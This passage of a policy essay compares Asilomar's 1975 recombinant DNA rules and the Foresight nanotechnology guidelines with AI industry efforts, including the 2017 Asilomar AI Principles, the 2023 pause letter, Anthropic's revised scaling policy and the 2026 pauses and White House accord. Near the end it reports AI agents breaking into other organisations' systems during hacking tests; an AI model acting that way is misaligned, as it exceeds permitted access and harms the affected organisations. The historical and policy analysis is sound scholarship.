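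The programme paid some attention to social consequences, but with little early success. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing on 9 April that year, quotes a National Academy of Sciences review of the NSF's efforts. In fiscal year 2001 the NSF invited proposals on the social implications of nanotechnology, but it received few and funded none. The reviewers blamed the design of the competition, in which social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same money and no social scientists sat on the committees judging the proposals.

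By 2003 the NSF had begun to require proposals for nanotechnology fabrication centres to cover societal implications, so it was willing to attach conditions to nanotechnology money. It asked applicants to study the technology's consequences but, unlike with recombinant DNA, did not ask them to follow a set of safety rules.

The Foresight Institute had a chance to ask for more at the 2003 hearing. The committee was considering a bill to establish the federal programme in law, and its briefing paper mentioned the institute's guidelines. Christine Peterson testified that safety rules were already drafted and "ready for critiquing" on the web. She thought early endorsement by companies might calm public fears.

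Peterson, however, made only one suggestion for the bill, a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists. She did not repeat Von Ehr's request for a pledge. She argued in her written statement that until the question of feasibility was settled, nobody could fund a development project or study its social effects properly. This order was sensible, because an agency was unlikely to impose safety rules on a machine that its advisers thought impossible. But it meant that the guidelines' best-placed advocate was asking Congress for a technical review instead of support for the guidelines.

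Another witness, the chemist Vicki Colvin, directed a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment. She told the committee that none of the specific technical challenges set by the National Nanotechnology Initiative involved self-replicating machines, the technology that concerned Foresight. She added that most academic researchers in the field saw substantial problems with the idea. She wanted the money spent on more immediate questions, such as what tiny particles do inside the body. She worried that mishandling those questions would damage the whole field's reputation, as she thought had happened in biotechnology.

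The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more favourable. He told the committee that nobody proposed to release non-biological replicators into nature, and that a ban on doing so was a cornerstone of "the ethical guidelines that the industry has come up with". He presumably meant the Foresight Guidelines, which he had praised earlier in the hearing. But two nonprofits had sponsored those guidelines, and the industry, apart from Zyvex, had shown little sign of adopting them.

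The political scientist Langdon Winner proposed a different kind of control, in which panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries, would hear evidence about nanotechnology and advise on policy. Cambridge had done something similar in 1976, but its board had particular laboratories to oversee, while a panel on molecular manufacturing would have had to judge designs on paper.

The guidelines reached other official audiences. Neil Jacobstein discussed them at a National Academy of Sciences workshop on the feasibility of molecular manufacturing in February 2005. David Forrest, who had reviewed several drafts, referred to them at a Senate roundtable on nanotechnology regulation in April 2006. Jacobstein lists these occasions in version 6, along with seminars, conferences and the names of people who sent comments, but he names no agency or foundation that made the guidelines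 a condition of its grants. He wanted such organisations to adopt them, so he had good reason to mention any he knew of.

He claimed more success in starting a useful discussion among researchers, policymakers and the public. But he admitted that talk of long-term risks and regulation had "made acceptance difficult", and the 2003 testimony suggests why. Biologists who accepted the NIH Guidelines could get back to work, whereas a chemist who endorsed the Foresight Guidelines gained nothing in the laboratory and seemed to concede that the field might one day produce runaway machines. Most of the chemist's colleagues doubted that idea, and Michael Crichton had just written a thriller about it.

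### Authority, or experiments to stop?

The evidence leaves two main explanations for the difference. One is authority, since the NIH could punish biologists who ignored its rules and the Foresight Institute had no such power. The other is that biologists had to hold back experiments they were about to do, while nanotechnologists had no replicator experiments to hold back.

Authority cannot explain the moratorium, which held before the NIH had any rules to enforce. It explains companies' behaviour only in part, through the possibility of future laws. Nanotechnology also had a potential authority in the NSF, which had imposed the NIH Guidelines on its own grants and so knew how to attach safety rules written elsewhere to its funding.

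If Von Ehr had got his wish in 2001, a chemist applying for money to make carbon nanotubes would have signed a pledge not to build a machine that could copy itself in nature, then done the same work as before. The rule would have been legally binding, but nobody could have broken it. The NIH Guidelines, by contrast, made some biologists wait months or years before they could start work.

This makes the second explanation look stronger, but having an experiment to stop can also give scientists a reason to break the rules. Robert Pollack, who had first objected to the tumour-virus experiment, told an interviewer that he was free to worry because he didn't need the technique for his own work, and that "a shade comes over your eyes" when the problem affects your own research. The San Francisco laboratory used an uncertified plasmid in the middle of a race, when federal grants were already at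 stake. Nobody knows how many laboratories would have done the same over several years if the rules had been purely voluntary. The moratorium is weak evidence because it lasted only seven months.

The experiments biologists were waiting to run probably gave them a reason to agree and gave the NIH definite activities to regulate. NIH funding then probably kept the rules in force when competition grew, and extended them to thousands of people who had not been at Asilomar. In nanotechnology, the lack of experiments seems a more basic problem than the lack of an authority to enforce rules, which it helps to explain. Federal agencies had little reason to adopt rules for a machine that nobody was building and that most of their researchers doubted anyone could build.

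Two cases are too few to settle this, and they differ in other ways. The people who asked for restraint in 1974 were leaders of their field, and three of the five organisers of Asilomar won Nobel Prizes. The drafters at Monterey were mostly outside the scientific mainstream, and funders might have ignored them even if replicators had been close to feasible. A better test would be a case where respected scientists ask colleagues to give up work that nobody can yet do. Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, may turn out to be such a case.

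## Did either process work?

Biologists followed the NIH Guidelines, but their compliance does not show that the guidelines were useful. Asilomar's success depends on whether the danger was real, whether the precautions would have contained it, whether research continued, and whether the public continued to trust the scientists. Well-informed people still disagree about the conference because these questions have different answers.

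### Was recombinant DNA dangerous?

The feared hazard never appeared. Paul Berg wrote in 2004 (quoted in Grace) that biologists had done hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years with no documented harm to public health. Part of the explanation, which biologists did not know in 1975, is that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. A bacterium with a gene from another species was therefore less novel than it seemed.

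George Church, a Harvard geneticist who has worked in the field since about the time of Asilomar, told Grace that a serious accident would require several unlikely things at once. A researcher would have to make something harmful by mistake and let it out, and it would have to survive, although almost any change to a wild organism makes it less fit. He thought that even if Berg's combination of SV40 and *E. coli* had caused disease, it probably would not have lasted outside the laboratory. But he did not rule accidents out. He recalled that researchers had altered a mousepox virus, expecting it to become milder, and had made it deadlier.

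James Watson later called the attempt at self-regulation a mistake. Berg conceded that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but he pointed out that they had lacked data, and he still thought caution had been sensible. His committee had never claimed that an accident was likely. He told Grace that most members privately expected little or no risk, but none could say the risk was zero.

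That is a reasonable basis for caution. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths, which could justify months of delay even though the delay would prove unnecessary 999 times in 1,000. The criticism that is harder to answer is that some of the missing evidence was already available. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented reassuring evidence about the laboratory strain K-12 at Asilomar, to little effect.

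### Would the precautions have worked?

The organisers of Asilomar expected weakened bacteria to provide most of the containment, but this part of the scheme had a flaw. The easiest way to weaken a bacterium is to delete a gene that it needs to make some nutrient. Researchers supply the nutrient in the laboratory, and an escaped bacterium should starve without it. But wild *E. coli* still make the nutrient and release it when they die and break open, so an escaped bacterium could feed on it.

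Decades later, Church and his colleagues tested the disabled strains by breaking open wild *E. coli* in their presence, and the disabled strains survived. Wild and laboratory *E. coli* tend to end up in the same places, such as guts and sewers, so an escaped bacterium could well have found broken cells to feed on. Church had a stake in the result, since he had developed his own method of disabling bacteria and suspected that the older one did not work. The finding shows that the designers had overestimated how quickly the strains would die, but not that the strains would have flourished or spread.

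How much this matters depends on the hazard. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the harm. If it could destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by roughly a month. The Asilomar scheme was therefore better suited to illnesses that a society could survive and learn from than to a hazard that could destroy it in a single outbreak. David Baltimore told her that he did not know whether the preparations would have prevented a disaster, and that the only way to find out might be to work through specific scenarios.

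Scientists could also have responded to a worse danger by stopping more of the research. They did defer a few kinds of experiment, but they would have given up far more by stopping most of the field. Richard Roblin, one of the organisers, recalled that some members of Berg's committee had opposed any moratorium because they considered free inquiry an absolute right. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Grace is unsure whether a group with these habits would have halted the field because of a suspected danger, and the events of 1975 didn't test this.

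The precautions made laboratories safer, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and Church both count this among the most important results of the conference. Many of the biochemists entering the field had never learned to handle microbes, and the precautions required them to learn.

### Did research go on?

The case for success is strongest on this measure. The moratorium ended, the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated, and Congress passed no statute. In 1980, five years after the conference, companies began testing bacterially produced human insulin on patients. Lewis credits Asilomar with helping to persuade Congress that the scientists could govern themselves, and traces later diagnostics, therapies and the sequencing of the human genome to the research that followed. Reynolds also judges the system a success, because the industry grew and the predicted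 epidemics never happened.

The rules burdened researchers, though scientists disagree about how much. Watson complained that "for a couple of years I just thought about regulations, not about science". David Hogness, who had led the subcommittee that prepared an early draft of the NIH rules, warned in 1977 that a costly bureaucracy would hold back real benefits. His example was insulin, for which demand was already outgrowing supply. Church remembers the recommendations as not very hard to follow and says that laboratories mostly had to build slightly fancier facilities. They may disagree partly because they had different kinds of work in mind, since the NIH Guidelines were far stricter on tumour viruses, which interested Watson, than on most other DNA.

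The rules probably also stayed strict for longer than the evidence required. Berg told Grace that after a year or two of oversight, most scientists had probably concluded that the rules were unnecessary, but the NIH did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. The delay was short by the standards of regulation, though people with diabetes, who stood to benefit from the research, might have judged it differently from the organisers.

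### Did the public's trust hold?

Berg thought that the scientists' greatest achievement was winning the public's trust. The people who drew attention to the risks were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments, and they had stopped work before anyone forced them to. This openness probably helped in Congress.

Outside Congress, the results were more mixed. Cambridge's city council imposed its ban on some of the research a few weeks after the NIH issued its rules. The environmental activist Jeremy Rifkin called for a national referendum on the research, and Science for the People sued the NIH for issuing the guidelines without an environmental impact statement. The legal writer John Barkstrom argued in 1985 that a sincere interest in safety had slowly become a "somewhat transparent shield" against government regulation. Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, also thought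 the attempt to avoid regulation looked self-serving.

Several participants came away bitter. William Blanpied, an official at the National Science Foundation, reported in a discussion published in 1985 that Singer had said she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years, and that Baltimore and Watson had also been very negative about the aftermath. Baltimore's view seems to have improved by 2003, when the astronomer Martin Rees described him as proud of the episode. Baltimore's reason was that society could block the research, so scientists had to be honest with it about the problems.

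Asilomar's long-term effects are harder to judge. Many people, especially in Europe, rejected genetically modified food in the 1990s, and Reynolds partly blames successful self-regulation, which had quieted public debate. But the dispute came two decades after Asilomar, and it involved farming, trade and food labels as well as trust in scientists. A different meeting in 1975 might have given the public more practice in discussing the technology, but it probably would not have settled the dispute.

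### What Asilomar left off the agenda

The organisers deliberately excluded weapons and what Berg called "ethics with a capital E", which included the genetic engineering of human beings. They knew about both subjects. Roblin had published an essay in *Science* on the responsible use of gene therapy, and Singer was a friend of the bioethicist Leon Kass, who was already asking what genetic medicine would commit future generations to. Commerce was on the agenda only through the safety limit on large-scale work, and nobody discussed who would own or profit from the results.

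Berg told Grace that the scientists suspected the Soviet Union, and perhaps the United States, of planning to use the technique for weapons, but felt they had no control over this and little useful to say about it. Baltimore said that he and his colleagues knew about the ethical questions but avoided them because they felt unqualified, as scientists, to answer them for the rest of civilisation.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, it emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed that Soviet researchers had misused recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons. The Soviet Union did this despite having signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so a statement from Asilomar would hardly have stopped it. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to Fred Iklé at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the treaty covered this kind of work. He later thought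 that worry about engineered germs had drawn attention away from natural ones, which he still considered better suited to use as weapons.

Sheldon Krimsky, the historian of the controversy, criticised the organisers' handling of dissent as well as the narrow choice of subjects. One working group disagreed with the conference's recommendations, and the organisers refused to publish its view at length beside their own. Krimsky suggested that they feared visible disagreement would invite outsiders to take control. If he was right, the published account made the agreement that reassured Congress look stronger than it was.

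Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science, law and the public, object that scientists chose the question Asilomar addressed. By defining the problem as keeping organisms inside laboratories, the scientists also decided which worries were relevant, and people with other worries had to wait until the technology had arrived. The two scholars also object to how scientists remember the event, because holding Asilomar up as a model strengthens the idea that researchers should act first and everyone else should react.

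Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of technology policy, calls Asilomar a missed opportunity. In her view, the participants turned a social question into a technical one, and disputes about values later returned in a more hostile form. She therefore wants governments to bring a much wider range of people into the discussion of gene editing early on.

The organisers replied that a wider agenda would have prevented any agreement, and there is some evidence for this. Grace reports that scientists later tried a process like Asilomar for stem cell research and apparently failed, because people disagreed about the moral status of embryos, which experiments could not settle. Lewis agrees that the organisers were right to separate the questions, but concludes that Asilomar therefore offers no guidance on complex social issues that arise ahead of a technology.

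This reply answers the complaint that the conference should have discussed everything in four days, but it is a poor answer to Jasanoff and Hurlbut because it doesn't explain why there was no other place to discuss the rest. Such a place was possible. The Human Genome Project later set aside 5 per cent of its annual budget for studying the ethical, legal and social implications of its work, according to congressional testimony by the chemist Vicki Colvin that Reynolds prints. Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers, praised that programme in 1995 and called for vigorous public debate on such issues, twenty years after they might have asked for a similar forum themselves.

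### The replicator that manufacturing did not need

The Foresight Guidelines are harder to judge because the machines they were meant to control still did not exist. They mainly concerned replicators that could live and multiply in nature. In June 2004, K. Eric Drexler and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued in their paper "Safe exponential manufacturing" that nobody would need to build one.

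In the 1980s Drexler took living cells, which multiply by copying themselves, as his model. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) describes a desktop-sized factory instead. Tiny machines fixed in place would make small parts, and other machines would join these into larger ones, as conveyor belts and robots do in an ordinary factory. People would increase production as they always have, by using tools to make more tools. A machine removed from the factory would be inert.

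The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed what a runaway replicator would need to combine in one tiny package. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the list:

- the ability to move through the environment
- a thin shell to keep out chemicals and ultraviolet light
- a complete set of blueprints and a computer to read them
- the ability to break down whatever chemicals it met into usable material
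- the ability to build new machines from that material

A factory machine needs only the last of these, since the factory would supply the rest. Adding the others would be difficult and would make the product worse, so a manufacturer would have no reason to try. This argument about incentives concerns designs that nobody had built, and its proponents wanted to calm fears that were hurting their field. Still, a critic would have to explain why a company would pay extra for a less efficient machine that could escape.

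Drexler had described the non-biological approach before the paper, in *Nanosystems* (1992). In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he wrote that researchers had begun discarding small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, which was before the Monterey workshop he attended. The drafters in 1999 therefore concentrated on a machine that one of them had already moved away from. Drexler said that if he could start again, he would describe desktop factories sooner and choose a "less appealingly alliterative" name than grey goo.

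In a lecture in July 2005, a year after the paper appeared, Martine Rothblatt complained that nearly half of the guidelines still dealt with self-replication, directly or indirectly. The 2004 company scorecard supports her complaint, since half of it concerned replicators. Rothblatt thought the guidelines could be read as following an unstated strategy, in which developers would reassure frightened people by banning self-replication and gain a "safe harbor" in which to develop everything else.

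Rothblatt did not want the subject dropped. Lewis reports that she proposed a treaty giving one international organisation exclusive rights over self-replicating machines, so that it could develop them safely. Ray Kurzweil added that the world would need such machines to defend itself against malicious ones. Freitas wanted a narrow legal ban on the most dangerous kind and lighter rules for the rest, much as governments let anyone buy a highway flare, license people who handle larger fireworks, and restrict nuclear explosives to a few states. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous replicator, because even an inefficient machine might appeal to someone malicious. After 2004 a rule against free-living replicators was still defensible, but there was much less reason to build the guidelines around it.

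Phoenix and Drexler considered weapons a greater problem, because people would find them easier to make and more worth paying for. The Monterey drafters had discussed weapons and misuse, but their detailed engineering advice, on vitamins, broadcasts and encrypted blueprints, was mainly about preventing accidents.

There is little to assess on the other measures. Nobody could test the safeguards. Research continued, but that isn't evidence that the guidelines worked, because they had never held any up. Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, found only one company, Zyvex, with the stated goal of building assemblers, and wrote that many scientists considered the project science fiction. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, the government had spent no research money on nanomachines by the time the National Research Council reported on them in late 2006.

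As for trust, Drexler blamed talk of grey goo for a pattern of "denial and polarisation", in which researchers on ordinary nanotechnology distanced themselves from his ideas to escape the fear. The guidelines may have contributed by keeping the focus on replicators. Their effect was surely small compared with that of a bestselling thriller, and few members of the public can have read them.

### The hazard that did arrive

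While the Foresight community debated replicators, companies began selling products that contained nanomaterials, substances made of extremely small particles or fibres. These do not copy themselves, and the concern about them is ordinary toxicity. Reynolds quotes Colvin as saying that the particles are small enough to enter parts of the body that ordinary inorganic materials can't reach. That makes them promising for delivering drugs, but it also means they might harm workers who breathe them in.

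By 2009, according to Lewis, a number of studies had found evidence that some nanomaterials could affect health or the environment, and some groups wanted a moratorium. He did not describe the studies or say how large the effects were, so his talk is better evidence of a real concern than of the amount of damage. He thought nanomaterials, rather than replicators, were the proper counterpart to recombinant DNA in 1975, because they existed, people were already exposed to them, and scientists could test how dangerous they were.

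He wanted researchers to copy Asilomar in being open, studying the problem properly, and changing the rules as knowledge improved. He also saw that the job would be harder than it had been for the biologists, because more countries and much more money were involved. The first Foresight Guidelines were little help because they were about molecular manufacturing. Neil Jacobstein added nanoscale materials to the guidelines in 2004, when those materials were already on the market.

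### Did the nanotechnology rules come too early?

Lewis thought they did, since no research was waiting for them, and he expected no serious discussion of the larger issues until most people believed the technology was likely to arrive soon. He also thought the early focus on controlling replication had distracted people from more important questions, such as what would happen to people's livelihoods if machines could make nearly everything, and whether governments would use a surveillance system built against malicious replicators to spy on their own citizens.

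Reynolds had defended the guidelines six years earlier. He expected them to protect the field from hasty laws, and he also argued that professional norms had advantages over law. In a community that shared those norms, many members could notice misconduct that officials would miss. Members might behave well even where no law could reach them, and newcomers would pick up the habit from colleagues.

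Reynolds took part in the Monterey workshop, so he was partly defending his own work. His argument about norms also fits the biologists' experience less well than he thought. A reporter and an activist group were among those who alerted the NIH to the known American violations of its rules. The hasty legislation he feared did not come, and in 2003 Congress passed a bill authorising nearly $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. The guidelines might have helped to keep legislators calm, but the House members who discussed the subject in 1999 were already enthusiastic.

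Lewis and Reynolds both favoured early discussion but disagreed about whether to write rules early. Lewis wanted conferences, books and even films about the consequences of molecular manufacturing, and Reynolds wrote that "discussion now prevents problems later". On the rules, the evidence favours Lewis. Within five years of the workshop, Drexler himself was publicly calling its central worry obsolete, and the first guidelines did not address the first hazard to reach workers and consumers. In Reynolds's favour, the attempt took few resources, and Jacobstein could add the warning about nanomaterials to an existing text when it was needed.

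## How have AI researchers and companies tried to repeat Asilomar?

### The principles of 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, held a conference at Asilomar on how to make AI beneficial. Many of the guests led the AI industry or soon would. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Elon Musk, one of the sponsors, spoke on a panel.

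The organisers also invited economists, lawyers and philosophers, along with Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. They gave whole sessions to jobs, law and ethics, the kind of subject that Paul Berg's committee had kept off its agenda in 1975. But their meeting was in one respect more closed than the biologists', where reporters had sat through the arguments. The organisers promised participants some confidentiality and published recordings only with the speakers' approval, though they expected to publish almost everything.

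The organisers used a more careful method of reaching agreement than the biologists' show of hands. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they collected opinions on how to manage AI from published reports and reduced them to a list of principles. They surveyed the guests before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed it, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

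A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to. One principle is that, since there is no consensus, researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was an urgent danger. He was more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the principle because he thought safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Both men signed the principles, so it is hard to tell from their signatures what either would have accepted as a rule.

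The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are mostly statements of aims. Teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", but the participants did not write any standards. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but the participants did not specify those measures either. An AI researcher could not have used the principles to decide whether a particular experiment was acceptable, as a biologist could with the biologists' statement.

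The rule on self-copying systems resembles the central worry of the Monterey workshop, and K. Eric Drexler, whose book had started the worry about replicators, was a link between the two meetings. He gave a short talk at the grant holders' workshop that preceded the conference, and sat on a panel with Amodei about what could go wrong with human-level AI. He is the only one of the twelve Monterey participants named in Conn's lists. Katja Grace, who had written the detailed study of Asilomar two years earlier, also attended. Drexler's involvement does not show that the drafters had the Foresight Guidelines in mind, since researchers had their own reasons to worry about self-improving software.

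Nobody could enforce the principles. The institute funded some research and could have made them a condition of its grants, but the companies at the meeting did not depend on its money. The principles received 5,720 signatures, but signing did not commit anyone to stop or change any particular work.

### The letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's next attempt was closer to what the biologists had done in 1974. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, repeated the 2017 principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and said this was not happening. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly,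 the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

Berg's committee had also tied its pause to the writing of rules, but its letter had eleven signers, several of whom were putting off their own experiments. The Future of Life Institute's letter drew 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, is first in the institute's list of prominent signers. Very few of the others can have been in a position to train a model more powerful than GPT-4, because very few organisations were, so most of them were asking someone else to stop. The list was also unreliable at first. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the letter leaked early and that people maliciously added false names before the checks were ready.

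The letter's limit was harder to apply than the biologists' limit had been. In 1974 a researcher knew before starting an experiment whether it would join tumour-virus DNA to a plasmid. Before training a model, a developer can only estimate how powerful it will be, and the institute did not say how to measure power. The limit would also have affected companies unevenly. OpenAI, which already had GPT-4, would have had to stop at once, while a competitor could have kept working until it caught up.

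The institute listed four precedents for a pause: human cloning, changes to the inherited human genome, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new abilities. Strangely, it left out recombinant DNA, although it had held its own conference at Asilomar and the biologists' seven-month moratorium was a closer match for a six-month pause than the abandonment of eugenics. The companies kept training larger models despite the call for a pause.

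### Rules that the companies wrote for themselves

In September 2023 Anthropic, which Amodei had founded with other former OpenAI employees, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised not to go further without stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels.

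The scheme resembles the biologists' four levels of containment. Biologists could usually assign an experiment to a level from the source of the DNA and the kind of bacterium, but an AI company has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests may not give a clear answer. Anthropic also left its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as it learned what more capable models could do.

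Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that followed with similar frameworks. These frameworks also influenced laws in California and New York and the European Union's AI rules, much as the biologists' provisional statement had given the NIH a text to work from. But the laws, as Anthropic (2026) describes them, have begun to require leading developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, whereas the NIH specified the precautions itself.

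The most important promise in Anthropic's policy was to pause. The company had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it withdrew that promise in version 3.0 and gave several reasons:

- Its tests had not settled whether models had crossed the danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was too little to prove that they were dangerous and enough to stop the company from arguing that they were safe. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.
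- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had called its strictest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others pushed ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund report another reason: the old policy had given the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

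The new policy still promises to delay models that could replace or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams, but only under narrow conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, while its own fall short. Neither promise applies in the kind of race where people worried about safety would most want a pause, such as when a careless rival is a few months behind, because Anthropic then has no secure lead and not all its competitors are careful.

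The old promise had been weaker than many people thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second extended the exception to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they noticed that it had let people believe the promise was firm. They disliked the change at first but later preferred open limits to a promise that nobody would keep. They also noted that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and now had to publish regular reports on risk, though it would still largely be "grading its own homework".

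The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any laboratory's promises. They asked why any other company would keep such a promise if one that had made safety its selling point would not.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting a trust the company set up to represent its long-term mission. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Neither arrangement lets outsiders hold the company to an old version. Anthropic issued three further versions between April and the end of May 2026. The NIH had relaxed its rules in response to evidence about the danger, whereas Anthropic dropped its pause largely because of what other companies and governments were doing.

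### Two more meetings at Asilomar

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary and discussed AI in biotechnology, among other subjects. On 8 and 9 April 2026, more than 100 experts from universities, government, campaigning groups and the AI industry met there to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological security.

*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven principles that followed. One is that AI systems must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that people must be able to override them even under severe time pressure. Another is that AI developers should assess new abilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks increase.

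The five organisers adopted the text themselves, based on the discussions, and did not report a vote, so their principles are weaker evidence of agreement than those of 2017. They described the principles as the first statement of an "Asilomar Process" and left carrying them out for later. The armies and companies that would have to follow the principles had not promised to do so.

### The pauses of summer 2026

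The demand for restraint then came from inside the companies, when more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Employees cannot order a company to stop training a model, but it would struggle to train one without them. That month, an essayist in the Observer quoted Anthropic as conceding that slowing the technology down, if it could be done effectively, "would likely be a good thing".

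The companies did stop some of their work that summer, after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

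In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses interrupted valuable work, which neither the 2017 principles nor the 2023 letter had done. The 1974 moratorium was different because biologists in many laboratories held back before any accident had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped after a breach, for their own reasons, and decided separately when to start again. A rival that had suffered no breach, or had not noticed one, could carry on.

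### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the whole industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities until work on preventing the risks could keep up. Under his plan, as outlined in Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, companies would first let independent safety reviewers work inside them. They would then coordinate safety standards within democratic countries, and eventually governments would reach global agreements. The plan also included strict limits on exports of AI chips.

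Altman and Musk, who ran the rival companies OpenAI and xAI, agreed with Amodei. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. This was a smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down, because a company can admit reviewers and keep training at full speed. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

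Antitrust law was another obstacle for AI companies. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to hold back a product may look like a scheme to protect profits. The biologists of 1974 had not faced this problem, because they were mostly university researchers competing for discoveries and had no customers who could complain that they had fixed a market. In November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, advised laboratories on how to reduce the antitrust risk.

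On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what they called super intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord brought in more of the main American developers than any single company's framework could, and it had a president's signature. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it has no penalty comparable to the NIH's power to withdraw a grant.

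### How commentators used Asilomar in 2026

By the autumn, journalists were asking whether the companies could do what the biologists had done. In October, Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, introduced a story from NPR's economics programme *Planet Money*. He described the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does, for fear of being left behind, and presented Asilomar as a case where scientists had solved a similar problem.

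The economic description fits both cases and matches the reason Anthropic gave in February. The history is slightly simplified, because the biologists had already managed to stop before they met. They used the conference to work out how to start again safely.

Homeland Security Newswire's commentator was more doubtful, and thought that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". The commentator cited the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. People died as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI were under even greater pressure, because both were competing for dominance before going public. The Boeing case is good evidence that competition can defeat self-regulation, but weaker evidence that it always does, since the companies that entered recombinant DNA research also had rivals and, by Berg's account, followed the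 NIH's rules.

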